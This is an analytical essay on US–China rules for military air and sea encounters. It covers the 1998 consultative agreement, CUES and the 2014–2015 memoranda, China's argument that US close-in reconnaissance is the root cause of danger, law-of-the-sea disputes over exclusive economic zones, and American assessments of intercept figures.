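# Chinese objections to US–China military encounter rules, and whether such rules can be a model for military AI

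## What the encounter rules say and how they came about

Since 1998 the United States and China have agreed on a series of talks and rules to keep their warships and military aircraft from colliding, but they have never agreed on what causes the danger. Washington attributes dangerous encounters to how pilots and captains behave, such as flying too close or cutting across another ship's bow. Beijing attributes them to the presence of American forces gathering intelligence off the Chinese coast.

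Encounter rules are agreed rules on how the ships and aircraft of two militaries behave when they meet, such as keeping their distance and signalling their intentions. They are a type of confidence-building measure, a step that makes military behaviour more predictable to a rival, usually without a treaty limit on anybody's weapons. Much of the friction between the US and Chinese militaries arises in the exclusive economic zone (EEZ). A state's territorial sea extends at most 12 nautical miles from its coast. The EEZ lies beyond it, out to 200 nautical miles, and gives the coastal state rights over resources but not full sovereignty. The U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2017) states that the air above an EEZ is international airspace, open to military surveillance flights that show due regard for safety and for other states' rights. Chinese officials call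 such flights close-in reconnaissance and dispute that the law of the sea permits them.

### The Soviet precedent

The Americans had had a similar experience with the Soviet navy. Before 1968, US and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed or interfered with one another many times, according to a Navy instruction that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes in *Incidents at Sea* (2009). Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. After two rounds of talks, as FAS recounts, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the 1972 Moscow summit.

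Under the agreement, ships must stay well clear of one another and use special signals to show what they are doing. They may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto their bridges. Aircraft may not rehearse attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. A 1973 protocol extended some of these protections to civilian ships. The agreement remains in force between the United States and Russia, and navy representatives from both sides meet every year to review how it is working.

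A clause that matters a good deal for what came later requires a ship watching another to use good seamanship so as not to "embarrass or endanger" it. The clause treats surveillance as a given and regulates only how ships carry it out. The negotiators did not have to consider EEZs, which were created after the agreement.

### Talks first: the 1998 agreement and the EP-3 collision

In January 1998 the two defence chiefs, William Cohen and Chi Haotian, signed the first US–China agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), in Beijing. It borrowed the annual meeting but not the rules. *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), the full text in "The World and Japan" Database, has nine short articles, none of which sets rules for how captains or pilots should act. It provides for an annual meeting of two or three days led by an admiral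 or general from each side, working groups of specialists, and special meetings on particular concerns. Communication between ships that encounter each other is only a suggested agenda topic.

Either government can stall this process. Both must agree to the agenda and to any special meeting, and agreement to a special meeting is hardest to get just after an incident. The details of the talks stay confidential, apart from an agreed summary. If the two sides disagree about what the agreement means, they consult. Either can leave on three months' notice. The agreement's stated purpose is a common understanding of what naval and air forces do "when operating in accordance with international law". Both governments could sign that wording because each had its own view of whether surveillance in an exclusive economic zone was in accordance with international law.

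The test came three years later, in April 2001, when a Chinese F-8 fighter intercepted a US Navy EP-3 over the South China Sea in good flying weather and the two collided. The EP-3 is a large four-engined aircraft that collects electronic signals. The fighter crashed and its pilot died, while the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at Lingshui air base on the Chinese island of Hainan. James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo, two American lawyers with ties to the US Naval War College, put the collision more than 75 miles from the island. In *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, they write that the Chinese side accused the EP-3 of deliberately turning into the fighter. They do not find this credible because the EP-3 was much slower and larger.

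Griffiths concluded in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (2010), a study for the same college, that the MMCA appeared to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the collision. It is hard to see how it could have, since the agreement set no standard for safe flying and did not require the two sides to meet afterwards.

It also did not help in March 2009, when Chinese government vessels and fishing trawlers harassed the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* at close range. That confrontation prompted FAS to suggest an agreement with China like the one between the US and the Soviet Union. The US and China agreed on rules of conduct five years later.

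### A code for navies

The rules first came from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a multilateral forum of the region's navies. In *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (2014), Zhou Bo of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science traces the idea to a 1994 proposal by New Zealand. The Australian navy wrote the first draft in 1999, according to Oh Dong-geon's Korean article on the limits of the code and how to improve it. Oh reports that China alone objected when the symposium took up the code in 2012. Its representatives argued that the word "code" sounded legally binding and that a text in English did not suit the Chinese navy.

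Two years later China hosted the symposium at Qingdao, and on 22 April 2014 its 21 members voted unanimously for the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). The name kept the word "code", but the Western Pacific Naval Symposium's *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014) disclaims legal force in three places, which presumably helped it win approval. Officers at Qingdao told Reuters that it was a "rules of the road" manual and not a way to settle territorial disputes, Rajagopalan reported in *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* (2014).

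Under CUES, commanders should keep a safe separation from foreign ships at all times, but the code gives no figure. They are to judge the distance from visibility, traffic, weather, the handling of both ships, engine reliability, crew training and their understanding of what the other ship intends. The code also lists acts that a "prudent commander might generally avoid", including aiming weapons or fire-control radar at the other side, lighting up a bridge or cockpit, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, and performing aerobatics near ships. Much of this list resembles the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. CUES also provides radio channels and procedures, with English as the default language, but a commander who makes contact need not disclose position or intentions.

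The symposium leaves disputes over incidents to the states concerned, although it accepts proposals for amending the code. The definitions in CUES limit what it covers. "Naval aircraft" expressly include unmanned ones, while the definition of "naval ship" lists warships, auxiliaries and submarines but does not mention uncrewed vessels. An unplanned encounter is one in which units meet "casually or unexpectedly", so it is not clear that the term covers a fighter sent to intercept a patrol aircraft.

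### The P-8 intercept and the 2014 memorandum

An encounter of that kind occurred four months after Qingdao, on 19 August 2014, when a Chinese naval J-11 fighter intercepted a US Navy P-8A Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft above China's EEZ. In *MOUs*, Dutton (2015) places the intercept about 220 nautical miles east of Hainan, while Kraska and Pedrozo give about 135 miles. By either figure, the P-8 was far outside the territorial sea.

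Dutton reproduces the account of the Pentagon's spokesman, Rear Admiral John Kirby. The J-11 crossed directly beneath the P-8 three times, once with 50 to 100 feet between them. It passed the P-8's nose at a right angle with its belly turned to show its weapons, which meant the Chinese pilot could not see the American aircraft. It then flew alongside with the wingtips less than 20 feet apart, and finally rolled over the P-8, passing within 45 feet. Nobody was hurt. Kirby called the flying "very close, very dangerous". The Chinese government rejected the criticism and said its pilot had kept a safe distance, according to a 2015 Reuters report on Marine Link.

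Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had already discussed rules of behaviour in June 2013, and in July 2014 both governments promised to finish them as soon as possible. Dutton says the scare over the intercept a month later energised Washington to get results before a November summit in Beijing.

The two defence ministries signed the rules on 10 November 2014, together with a second memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. Neither memorandum is binding, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China*. The preamble in the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014) records that China is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and that the United States, which is not, "supports and observes customary international law as reflected in" the convention.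 The preamble does not specify what the convention permits in an EEZ.

The rules themselves are in annexes, which the two sides can change or add to by mutual consent. The first annex sets out terms of reference. The second, on meetings between ships, largely repeats CUES and the international collision regulations, and adds a warning against unsafe approaches by small craft. *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* records that China held that its coast guard was not covered, which limited the annex's reach. The civilian trawlers in the *Impeccable* incident were not naval vessels either.

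### The air-to-air supplement of 2015

Encounters between military aircraft, like the one involving the P-8, were not covered until a third annex. The ministries signed it in September 2015, according to the Department of Defense's cover text for the supplement (2015), just before Xi's state visit to Washington. The China analyst Bonnie Glaser gives the most detailed description in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (2015). She wrote that the intercepting pilot should keep a safe separation and the pilot of the intercepted aircraft should avoid reckless manoeuvres. A "prudent pilot" does not hamper the other aircraft's ability to manoeuvre safely or approach it at an uncontrolled rate. Crews should identify themselves and state their intentions over the radio, in English. They should also refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures".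 The Himalayan Times highlighted that line in *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*, but noted that there was no evidence that rudeness had played a part in any recent encounter.

The qualifications are as important as the rules. The parties follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) quotes this phrase and others, such as "when in the interest of flight safety". Glaser reads this language as allowing either side to set the rules aside in some circumstances. She gives the example of a US bomber crossing China's air defence identification zone to demonstrate freedom of navigation, which would probably not answer a Chinese interceptor. The annex sets no minimum distance and does not cover emergency landings, although an emergency landing had turned the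 EP-3 collision into a diplomatic crisis. The parties discuss incidents at the MMCA meetings, and no outside body rules on them.

Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed sharply about the value of the result. Glaser thought it was groundbreaking. Zhang Junshe, a researcher at the Chinese navy's institute, expected it to be "extremely useful" in guiding encounters over the ocean, China Daily reported in *China, US seal deals on defense* (2015). Kraska and Pedrozo thought it was worse than useless. They argue that international law already obliges military pilots to fly with due regard for others, and that the text weakens this duty by saying they "should" do so. They add that the annex encourages radio contact but states that it isn't required, and that it lets each side keep its distance according to its own "national rules".

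The U.S. Navy handbook supports Kraska and Pedrozo's starting point, also concluding that the annex creates no new substantive obligations. Their charge of dilution is weaker. According to the handbook, the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the treaty they want the two sides to obey, requires military aircraft only to show due regard for the safety of *civil* aircraft. A fighter pilot closing on a patrol aircraft is bound by customary law, which is stated very generally. The annex's provisions on uncontrolled closing speeds and the separate duties of interceptor and intercepted aircraft are more specific, and give the two sides something definite to argue about after an encounter.

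### The intercept under the later rules

If the annex had been in force during the P-8 encounter in August 2014, the interceptor's duty to keep a safe separation would have covered the passes underneath and the flight alongside. Crossing the P-8's nose blind could fairly count as hampering another aircraft's ability to manoeuvre safely. The display of weapons would come under a provision, mentioned in the handbook, against acts that the other side may see as provocative. The roll fits less neatly. CUES and the 1972 agreement discourage aerobatics around ships, so the rules on separation and provocation would have to cover a roll near another aircraft. The P-8's crew would have had to avoid reckless manoeuvres, and Kirby's account describes none on their part.

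If Kirby's distances were right, the Chinese pilot would have broken several of the rules. But Beijing said the pilot kept a safe distance, and the annex gives no figure that the Americans could have cited to show otherwise. They could have raised the matter confidentially at the next MMCA meeting.

None of the rules addresses whether the P-8 should have been there. An American lawyer could cite the provisions in both sets of rules that affirm freedom of overflight, though these concern declared warning areas. A Chinese lawyer would reply that this freedom does not extend to military aircraft, or that it depends on notice to the coastal state or its consent. Kraska and Pedrozo acknowledge that China has long insisted on this. *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), published by China-US Focus days after the 2014 summit, called the memorandum a step forward but judged it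 unlikely to prevent some future incidents, because it did not address the two countries' fundamental differences. Even if the J-11 pilot had followed all of the later annex, the fighter would still have intercepted the P-8, and Beijing would still have objected to the patrol.

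## China's case: the surveillance is the danger, not the lack of rules

Chinese officials and scholars have explained their objection to patrols like the P-8's in much the same way for more than a decade. Their argument has four steps:

1. Dangerous encounters happen near China because American forces go there to gather intelligence.
2. The missions are so frequent and so close that an accident is likely sooner or later, however well each crew behaves.
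3. Rules of conduct may make a single encounter safer, but they leave the number of encounters and the reason for them unchanged.
4. The remedy is therefore to reduce the missions or stop them.

Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, wrote that every "lethally dangerous" encounter between the two militaries had occurred in China's EEZ, and that there would be none if American ships and aircraft stayed away. The fullest statement on the likelihood of accidents is *Potential Dangers Posed by the US Military's Close-in Reconnaissance* (2016), by Wu Zurong, a researcher at the China Foundation for International Studies. Wu expected the United States to want more intelligence as Chinese weapons improved, and expected Chinese forces to keep tracking the American missions. Wu wrote that both sides were trying to follow the 2014 memorandum, but that nobody could rule out mistakes.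 In Wu's worst case, one side would take the other's careless mistake for a deliberate act and retaliate at once.

The number of flights gives China's argument some force. The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a Chinese think tank that tracks American forces, counted about 1,200 missions by large US reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2025, or more than three a day, according to Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026). The number had risen moderately since 2024, mainly because of uncrewed aircraft and wider access to Philippine air bases. China's reasoning resembles that of safety engineers, who prefer to remove a hazard before they train people to work around it.

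But calling the patrol the root cause assumes that the P-8, rather than the J-11, should have given way. The August 2014 intercept depended on both aircraft being there, and nobody would have complained if the J-11 had stayed a few hundred yards away.

Evidence from a Chinese scholar also counts against the part about frequency. Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University who directs SCSPI, estimated in *The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S* (2022) that the two militaries meet more than ten times a day in the waters around China, and described most of these meetings as safe and professional. Hu traced most confrontations to four situations. In three, US forces approach the territorial waters and airspace of the mainland and Hainan, enter those that China claims around the Paracel Islands, or pass within 12 nautical miles of Scarborough Shoal or Chinese-held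 features in the Spratlys. In the fourth, either side gets too close while watching the other's exercises. Hu's example is an American U-2 spy plane that entered airspace China was using for live-fire drills in August 2020.

If thousands of encounters a year end safely, the American presence alone cannot explain the few that do not. Hu's list supports a demand that US forces stay farther away in certain places and keep out of live-fire areas, which is narrower than the official demand.

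### The official statements, 2014 to 2026

Four days after the P-8 intercept, Defence Ministry spokesman Yang Yujun used the standard phrase, calling large-scale and frequent American close-in reconnaissance "the root cause of accidents", according to DW's *China defends US intercept* (2014). The following week he said Washington should "reduce or halt close surveillance of China", as NPR's *China warns U.S. over surveillance flights* (2014) reported. He also said the flights were becoming more frequent, ranging more widely and coming closer to the coast, and that they clustered around Chinese exercises and weapons tests. Two years later Wu reported that China was demanding an end to all close-in reconnaissance, again to eliminate "the root cause".

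On 26 May 2023, a Chinese J-16 fighter crossed within 400 feet of the nose of an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, which shook in the fighter's wake. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that America's long-term and frequent surveillance caused the security problems at sea and that Washington should stop it immediately, according to AFP's *Beijing blames US 'provocation' for South China Sea fighter jet incident* (2023).

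A few days later the defence minister, Li Shangfu, faced questions on the subject at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore. A Chinese warship had just cut across the bow of the US destroyer *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait, passing within 150 yards. According to Breaking Defense's *'Mind your own business'* (2023), Li answered that China already had codes for sea and air with many countries, then asked "why did all those incidents happen in areas near China". He said the best way to prevent them was for foreign ships and aircraft not to come close. He saw no point in their going there and told other countries to "mind your own business". Li was arguing that encounter rules were not enough, without rejecting them.

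After maritime safety talks in Shanghai in April 2025, the two governments named different dangers. The US Indo-Pacific Command spoke of reducing "unsafe and unprofessional" Chinese actions, while the Chinese ministry said American reconnaissance, surveys and drills were likely to cause misunderstandings (Tang, *US And Chinese Military Officials Hold Talks On Maritime Security*, Associated Press). In a statement published by Newsgd in November 2025, the Chinese side said the MMCA talks had helped frontline forces behave more safely, but repeated its opposition to close-in reconnaissance. On 1 June 2026, after talks in Hawaii, the Chinese military again opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China" (CGTN, 2026).

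The next statement, China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), does not mention reconnaissance. It describes a "candid, pragmatic and constructive" exchange at the Shanghai talks of 18 to 20 November and a review of the 2014 memorandum. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen during the talks, so politeness is a likelier explanation for the omission than a change of policy. China's charge has barely changed over the whole period, but its demands have varied with the state of relations. Yang asked for fewer flights or none, Mao asked for an immediate stop, and the military stated its opposition in 2025 and 2026 without making a specific demand.

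Some Chinese commentators have started to focus on countries other than the United States. Hu told Global Times in June 2026 that the biggest risk in the South China Sea was now Japan and the Philippines. The same month, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026), held Washington responsible for its allies' actions too. Its examples included a Dutch frigate near the Paracels and a Canadian one in the Taiwan Strait. On that view, cutting American patrols would no longer be enough.

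### Who may operate in the exclusive economic zone

China uses the law of the sea to argue that the patrol should give way, not the interceptor. The United States can cite Article 58 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives all states freedom of navigation and overflight in another state's exclusive economic zone (EEZ), along with other lawful uses of the sea related to those freedoms. China can cite the convention's requirement that states have due regard for the coastal state's rights, and a clause reserving the high seas for peaceful purposes, which also applies in the EEZ. It argues that spying on a country's defences is hardly peaceful and is not what the drafters meant by navigation. Brazil and India also read the convention as limiting foreign military activity, declaring when they ratified it that foreign militaries need the coastal state's consent to hold exercises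 in its EEZ.

American lawyers reply that "peaceful purposes" rules out aggression, not all military activity, since otherwise no navy, China's included, could train on the high seas. The convention's structure also strongly supports their position. Under Article 19, a ship's passage through the territorial sea is no longer innocent if the ship collects information to the prejudice of the coastal state's security. The articles on the EEZ contain no such restriction, which is hard to explain if the drafters meant to forbid surveillance there.

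The United States never joined the convention, which gives Beijing an easy retort. In Singapore Li complained of "some country" that takes "a selective approach to rules and international laws", and CGTN (2023) reported his warning against "hegemony of navigation". Washington answers that the navigation rules are also customary law, which binds even states that have not signed. A Pentagon official quoted in 2023 by the 315th Airlift Wing said American forces were operating where all countries have "every right to be under international law". But customary law depends on what states do and accept, and China has long refused to accept Washington's position.

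Chinese statements often claim more than the EEZ argument can support. Mao said the surveillance harmed China's sovereignty, and Wu wrote of "China's airspace" over the EEZ, but a coastal state has no sovereignty over the air above that zone. Li said the *Chung-Hoon*'s transit was not "innocent passage", according to Air Force Times (2023). That test applies to the territorial sea, and the Taiwan Strait is wide enough for ships to pass through without entering it. Even the flights that Hu criticizes as too close stayed outside the 12-nautical-mile territorial limit, on the figures given. An RC-135 came within 20 nautical miles of the baseline off Shandong in September 2021, and a P-8A came within about 16 in the Taiwan Strait that November.

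The complaints concern two kinds of American mission. Reconnaissance aircraft collect intelligence, usually without publicity. Freedom-of-navigation operations challenge particular maritime claims by sending ships or aircraft through the disputed area, and Hu objects to the accompanying announcements. A government could consistently accept one kind of mission and oppose the other, but the Chinese military opposes both. In its June 2026 statement, as CGTN reported it, the military objected to actions that undermine China's sovereignty under the "pretext" of freedom of navigation and, separately, to close-in reconnaissance, without indicating which objection it would give up.

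In response to Li, Richard Marles, then Australia's defence minister, told Breaking Defense that militaries should meet safely and professionally even where their countries disagree about navigation rights. The 2014 memorandum works on the same principle. Zhou doubted that safe conduct could be separated so easily from the dispute over rights. Zhou asked whether the Chinese navy should keep a safe distance from American ships or aircraft that it believes are harming China, and saw "no easy answer". A captain who thinks the patrol itself is wrong has a reason to crowd it, and obeying a distance rule would mean giving up that resistance.

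### China's own surveillance

An obvious objection is that China conducts such surveillance of others too. Zhou paraphrased the American version of this objection as "you are welcome to conduct reconnaissance on us if you want." He replied that Washington gave up nothing by offering this, because China had neither the means nor the intention to spy on the continental United States from close range. He added that Americans do not honor the offer, since US F-22 fighters had intercepted Russian military aircraft 55 miles off Alaska in September 2014.

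The Alaskan case does not show hypocrisy, because Washington claims a right to patrol off other countries' coasts and accepts that those countries may send aircraft to observe the patrols. Zhou does not suggest that the F-22s flew dangerously. The point about means was stronger in 2015 than it is now. *Reconnaissance setup boosts carrier situational awareness* (Liang, October 2026) reported that Japan's Defence Ministry had been tracking Chinese military aircraft, most of them reconnaissance planes, while the carrier *Liaoning* trained in the western Pacific. A Chinese expert suggested that the aircraft were gathering intelligence for the carrier group.

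In 2023, Li said that Chinese ships and aircraft "never go near other countries' airspace and waters", according to a news report on Today in the Markets. But Hu had already written that both sides conduct close reconnaissance of each other's operations, and that in most cases China responds to American forces just as the United States and Japan respond to Chinese forces in the waters around their own countries.

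Japan is a harder test of whether China's position is consistent. In June 2025 Japan said Chinese fighters had flown unusually close to its patrol aircraft while two Chinese carrier groups were training in the western Pacific. *Japan's close-range reconnaissance a security threat, China says* (Wang, 2025) quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian, who called Japanese surveillance of "China's normal military activities" the "root cause" of the risk. In October 2026 Japan reported 442 scrambles against Chinese and Russian aircraft in six months, 285 of them against Chinese aircraft. Xinhua's *国防部：日方窥视滋扰中方正当行动暴露受迫害妄想症* (2026) reported the Chinese Defence Ministry's reply that the figures proved how often Japan spied on and harassed legitimate operations.

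Beijing blames foreign forces for approaching when encounters happen off China, and in its disputes with Japan it blames Japanese forces for coming out to observe Chinese forces. The principle that nobody should watch Chinese forces at close range could cover both positions. But that principle no longer depends on whose coast the forces are near, and China's own reconnaissance flights would violate it if it applied to every country.

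### Whether safer encounters invite more patrols

Beijing's suspicion of encounter rules goes beyond their leaving the cause untouched. It also suspects that they make matters worse, in two ways.

One worry is that if China agrees how an interceptor should behave towards a surveillance aircraft, American lawyers may argue that it has accepted the aircraft's right to be there. Zhou insisted that China would not "legalize" American military activity in its EEZ by signing. It helps that the memorandum does not address whether such activity is legal. Zhou also approved of the text naming no location. The rules therefore apply wherever the two militaries meet, which suited a Chinese navy that was starting to sail further afield.

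The other worry is that safety measures could encourage riskier behavior. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says Chinese leaders see crisis hotlines and similar measures as being like seat belts for a speeding driver, who feels safer and drives faster. The two American scholars use this comparison to summarize what experts say about Chinese thinking, and they quote no Chinese official who uses it. Michael Swaine, who spent years in unofficial crisis talks with Chinese counterparts, similarly writes in *Avoiding the Abyss* (2024) that Chinese officials tend to think Washington wants guardrails so that it can continue the activities that cause the crises.

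The seat-belt theory is right only if fear of a collision holds American patrols back, and there is little sign that it does. The P-8 was still patrolling off Hainan thirteen years after the EP-3 collision, before the memorandum existed. SCSPI itself attributed the growth in flights in 2025 to uncrewed aircraft and Philippine bases, not to safer encounters. In Wu's account, the level of reconnaissance depended on American policy towards China. It was intense until Nixon's visit in 1972, almost stopped while Washington sought Beijing's support against Moscow, and rose again after the Soviet collapse. If Wu's history is right, rules of conduct have little to do with how often the Americans come. The legal worry is better founded, because rules that both sides follow for years do start to look like acceptance of the patrols.

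### Politics before procedure

China also cares how such agreements present the relationship. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *US, China Agree on Military Protocols* (2014) reports that China refused an encounters agreement for years because it would imply that the two countries were adversaries, as the United States and the Soviet Union had been. China had relented by the 2014 summit. Zhou found the Soviet comparison flattering, because only "two giants with almost equal strength" had signed such an agreement before, and the memorandum put the weaker Chinese military on something like an equal footing.

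The companion memorandum of 2014, on notifying each other of major military activities, covers developments in policy and strategy and the observation of exercises. The White House said it would prioritise adding a mechanism for notice of ballistic missile launches. Freeman and McFarland note that the two sides later named their defence telephone link as a way to pass on this information. Each government learns something about the other's plans through notification, which is closer to Beijing's concerns than pilots' conduct is. But the listed subjects do not include reconnaissance flights, so this memorandum also left out the patrols that China most wanted to discuss.

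Chinese officers usually begin with politics when they discuss what would make military relations work. Erickson (2019), in *US-China Military-to-Military Relations*, lists the concessions they typically ask Washington to make first: ending arms sales to Taiwan, ending the Taiwan Relations Act and revising American laws that restrict military contacts. Senior officers periodically also ask for an end to close-in reconnaissance. According to South China Morning Post's *Shangri-La Dialogue*, Li said in 2023 that the channels were open "but we have our principles", the most basic being mutual respect. China had just declined a meeting between Li and the US defence secretary, mainly because Li was under American sanctions.

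The 2026 statements follow the same order in friendlier language. The Chinese military introduced the Hawaii talks as guided by the "important consensus" on relations with Washington and based on "equality and respect", and only then mentioned air and maritime safety. Global Times (2026) reported that, after crisis communication talks in Washington that November, a Defence Ministry spokesperson said the talks were about how to deliver on the two presidents' consensus. Chinese officials present a working channel as a result of good relations, whereas American officials consider it useful whatever the state of relations.

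Swaine says American officials want to focus on crisis management, meaning ways to defuse a crisis before it turns into fighting. Chinese officials want to start with prevention, by discussing what they see as the causes, such as US military activity along China's coast and support for Taiwan and the Philippines. Swaine found that this disagreement has been a significant obstacle to official talks, though it has not stopped detailed unofficial ones. He proposes two tiers of talks, in which senior civilian and military figures discuss the policies behind crises while the defence establishments work on the mechanisms for managing them. He thinks Beijing is unlikely to move on official crisis talks unless it feels they address some of the causes. Washington accepts that prevention matters but resists any discussion that treats American conduct near China as the main or only thing to change.

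The ministries demand an end to the missions, but individual Chinese writers have suggested smaller steps. Wu proposed that the US military start by limiting its reconnaissance to waters and airspace that both countries recognise as international. That would still require Washington to give up flights it considers lawful. Hu wrote that China has neither the ability nor any serious intention to drive American forces out of the western Pacific, and called coexistence the rational choice. Zhou objected to the patrols but welcomed the memorandum because it was written for the officers, sailors and airmen who meet every day, whereas earlier channels had dealt only with strategy. He expected more such measures as long as the two countries lacked confidence in each other.

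## American assessments: who wants safer encounters, and have the rules worked?

Chinese officials say US patrols cause the danger. Some American analysts reply that the danger is useful to China because it gives the United States a reason to limit patrols that Beijing has no other good way of stopping. If these analysts are right, the two countries want different things from the encounter rules they have both signed.

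### Why Beijing might prefer some risk

The China scholar Rush Doshi argued in *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations* (2020), a Brookings memo, that China relies on dangerous intercepts "to impose risk on U.S. operations near China's coast" and so deter reconnaissance and freedom-of-navigation operations. Doshi later worked on the Biden administration's National Security Council staff.

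American crews fly routine missions far from home that Washington intends to continue, so they benefit when Chinese pilots behave predictably. China wants the missions to end but cannot shoot the aircraft down without risking war. When a Chinese fighter passes within a few dozen feet, the next mission looks riskier to the people who approve it. If every Chinese pilot obeyed the rules, Beijing would lose this means of pressure and the missions would continue.

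Kraska and Pedrozo attribute a similar aim to China, "to drive U.S. surveillance from the region". They think Beijing signed the 2015 air-to-air annex because it wanted a trophy that showed it to be Washington's equal. Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, looks more at military contacts in general. He finds that their benefits are real but limited and in some respects favour the Chinese military, and he thinks Beijing is unwilling to give as much as it gets.

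Mark Valencia, a critic of the patrols, agrees with Doshi that the intercepts are deliberate. Writing in The Diplomat in October 2015, when he was attached to a Chinese research institute in Hainan, he said most encounters were planned and intentional. If the United States persisted off China's coast, he wrote, it "must expect to be challenged". Both writers leave open whether the danger is deliberate too, since a fighter can challenge a patrol aircraft from half a mile away.

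Some of the record fits Doshi's thesis poorly. If most encounters are safe, as Hu estimates, Beijing uses risk as a tool sparingly, if at all. The risk also falls on China, whose pilot was the one who died in 2001. And the patrols have continued, so the deterrence has had little success. But a government can keep up a policy that does not work, so the continued patrols are better evidence of how well the tactic works than of whether Beijing has adopted it.

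Doshi also limits the thesis to Asia. He argues that elsewhere the two countries have equivalent interests in managing crises, because Chinese forces are also far from home. If he is right, China should favour predictable behaviour more as its navy sails further. Zhou's approval of a memorandum that names no location is some evidence for this view.

### Three complaints about the rules

American critics have found fault with the rules themselves on quite different grounds, and their complaints call for different remedies.

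Doshi argues that the MMCA and the 2014 memorandum are less binding, detailed, operational and effective than the US–Soviet agreement they copy, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. He is right that they are less binding, but only partly right that they are less detailed, because the 2015 annex is at least as specific about encounters between aircraft as the 1972 text, which is mostly about ships. The larger gap is that the rules still don't cover China's coast guard or its maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that serves military purposes. Doshi wants both brought in. He also notes that Washington and Moscow had a separate agreement on preventing dangerous military activities, through which commanders tried to reduce the chance of an accidental war, while the United States and China have no similar agreement.

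A binding text might not change much where the two sides dispute the right to be present. In February 1988, while the 1972 agreement was in force, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea. Moscow denied that the American ships had a right of innocent passage there. The following year the two governments addressed that dispute directly by agreeing on a common reading of the passage rules.

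Kraska and Pedrozo argue that the air-to-air annex dilutes existing law, and they expect it to help Beijing argue its case after the next collision. Because the annex also gives duties to the intercepted crew, China could again blame the American pilot, as it did in 2001. They also object that a bilateral deal makes the dispute look like a good-faith disagreement over law, when they believe China is breaking rules that every other country accepts.

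Their prediction failed in at least one case where it could have come true. After the J-16 crossed the nose of an RC-135 in May 2023, the Chinese Foreign Ministry based its reply on the surveillance, as it had before the annex existed, rather than on the American crew's duties. Another clause seems easier to use in the way they fear. According to Valencia, the annex tells each side not to interfere with activities inside a warning area that the other has declared. The same sentence then affirms that military ships and aircraft always enjoy freedom of navigation and overflight. If an American aircraft flies into a declared Chinese exercise area, as Hu says a U-2 did in 2020, each government can cite a different part of that sentence to support its position.

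Valencia himself complained that the rules avoid the dispute that causes the encounters, and called the memorandum a "milquetoast unenforceable agreement to disagree". This is hardly an American criticism, given where he worked and that he wanted Washington to explain what its patrols do and whether it needs them. For instance, he asked whether dropping sonar buoys counts as placing research equipment in the sea. Under the law of the sea, placing such equipment in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone requires that state's consent.

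He also explained why neither side is likely to give way. China's strategy is to keep American forces out of the nearby seas in a war, and the American response is to cripple the sensors and communications that strategy depends on. Peacetime reconnaissance patrols help the United States find them. An agreement about the patrols would therefore affect both countries' war plans, so it would be hard to reach as part of a text on flight safety.

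The two countries probably could not have agreed on any rules without avoiding the dispute. Valencia mentions reports that the annex was delayed because China insisted that the United States first stop its surveillance. China then signed without getting that. If the reports are right, Beijing gave up its main demand to conclude a safety agreement, which suggests that it has some interest in safety.

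### Counting dangerous intercepts

The best-known figures on whether the rules changed behaviour come from the Pentagon. In October 2023 it declassified images of Chinese intercepts, and Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defence responsible for Asia, said that Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. Intercepts of allied aircraft brought the total to nearly 300.

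The number comes from one party to the dispute. American crews and commanders recorded the incidents, American officials decided which were risky, and the public saw footage of only a small sample. The number excludes ships and does not break the two years down by month or place. It also excludes the intercepts that went well, so nobody outside the two militaries can tell whether Chinese pilots flew more dangerously or just intercepted more often.

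Hu's estimate of ten encounters a day would mean about 7,300 over two years, so the 180 risky encounters in the air would be roughly one in forty. Hu was counting ships as well as aircraft, so the risky share of air encounters must have been higher. Even so, dangerous flying was the exception in the worst period the Pentagon has described.

The timing of the intercepts is more informative than their total. The air-to-air rules had been in place for about six years, since September 2015, when the surge began. After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, Pentagon officials reported that dangerous intercepts of American aircraft had become less frequent. The rules stayed the same throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain both the rise and the fall, whereas relations between the two governments did change. A drop soon after a summit also suggests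 that senior Chinese leaders can restrain their pilots when they want to. That supports Doshi's view of intercepts as an instrument of policy and counts against the idea that they are mostly the work of reckless individuals.

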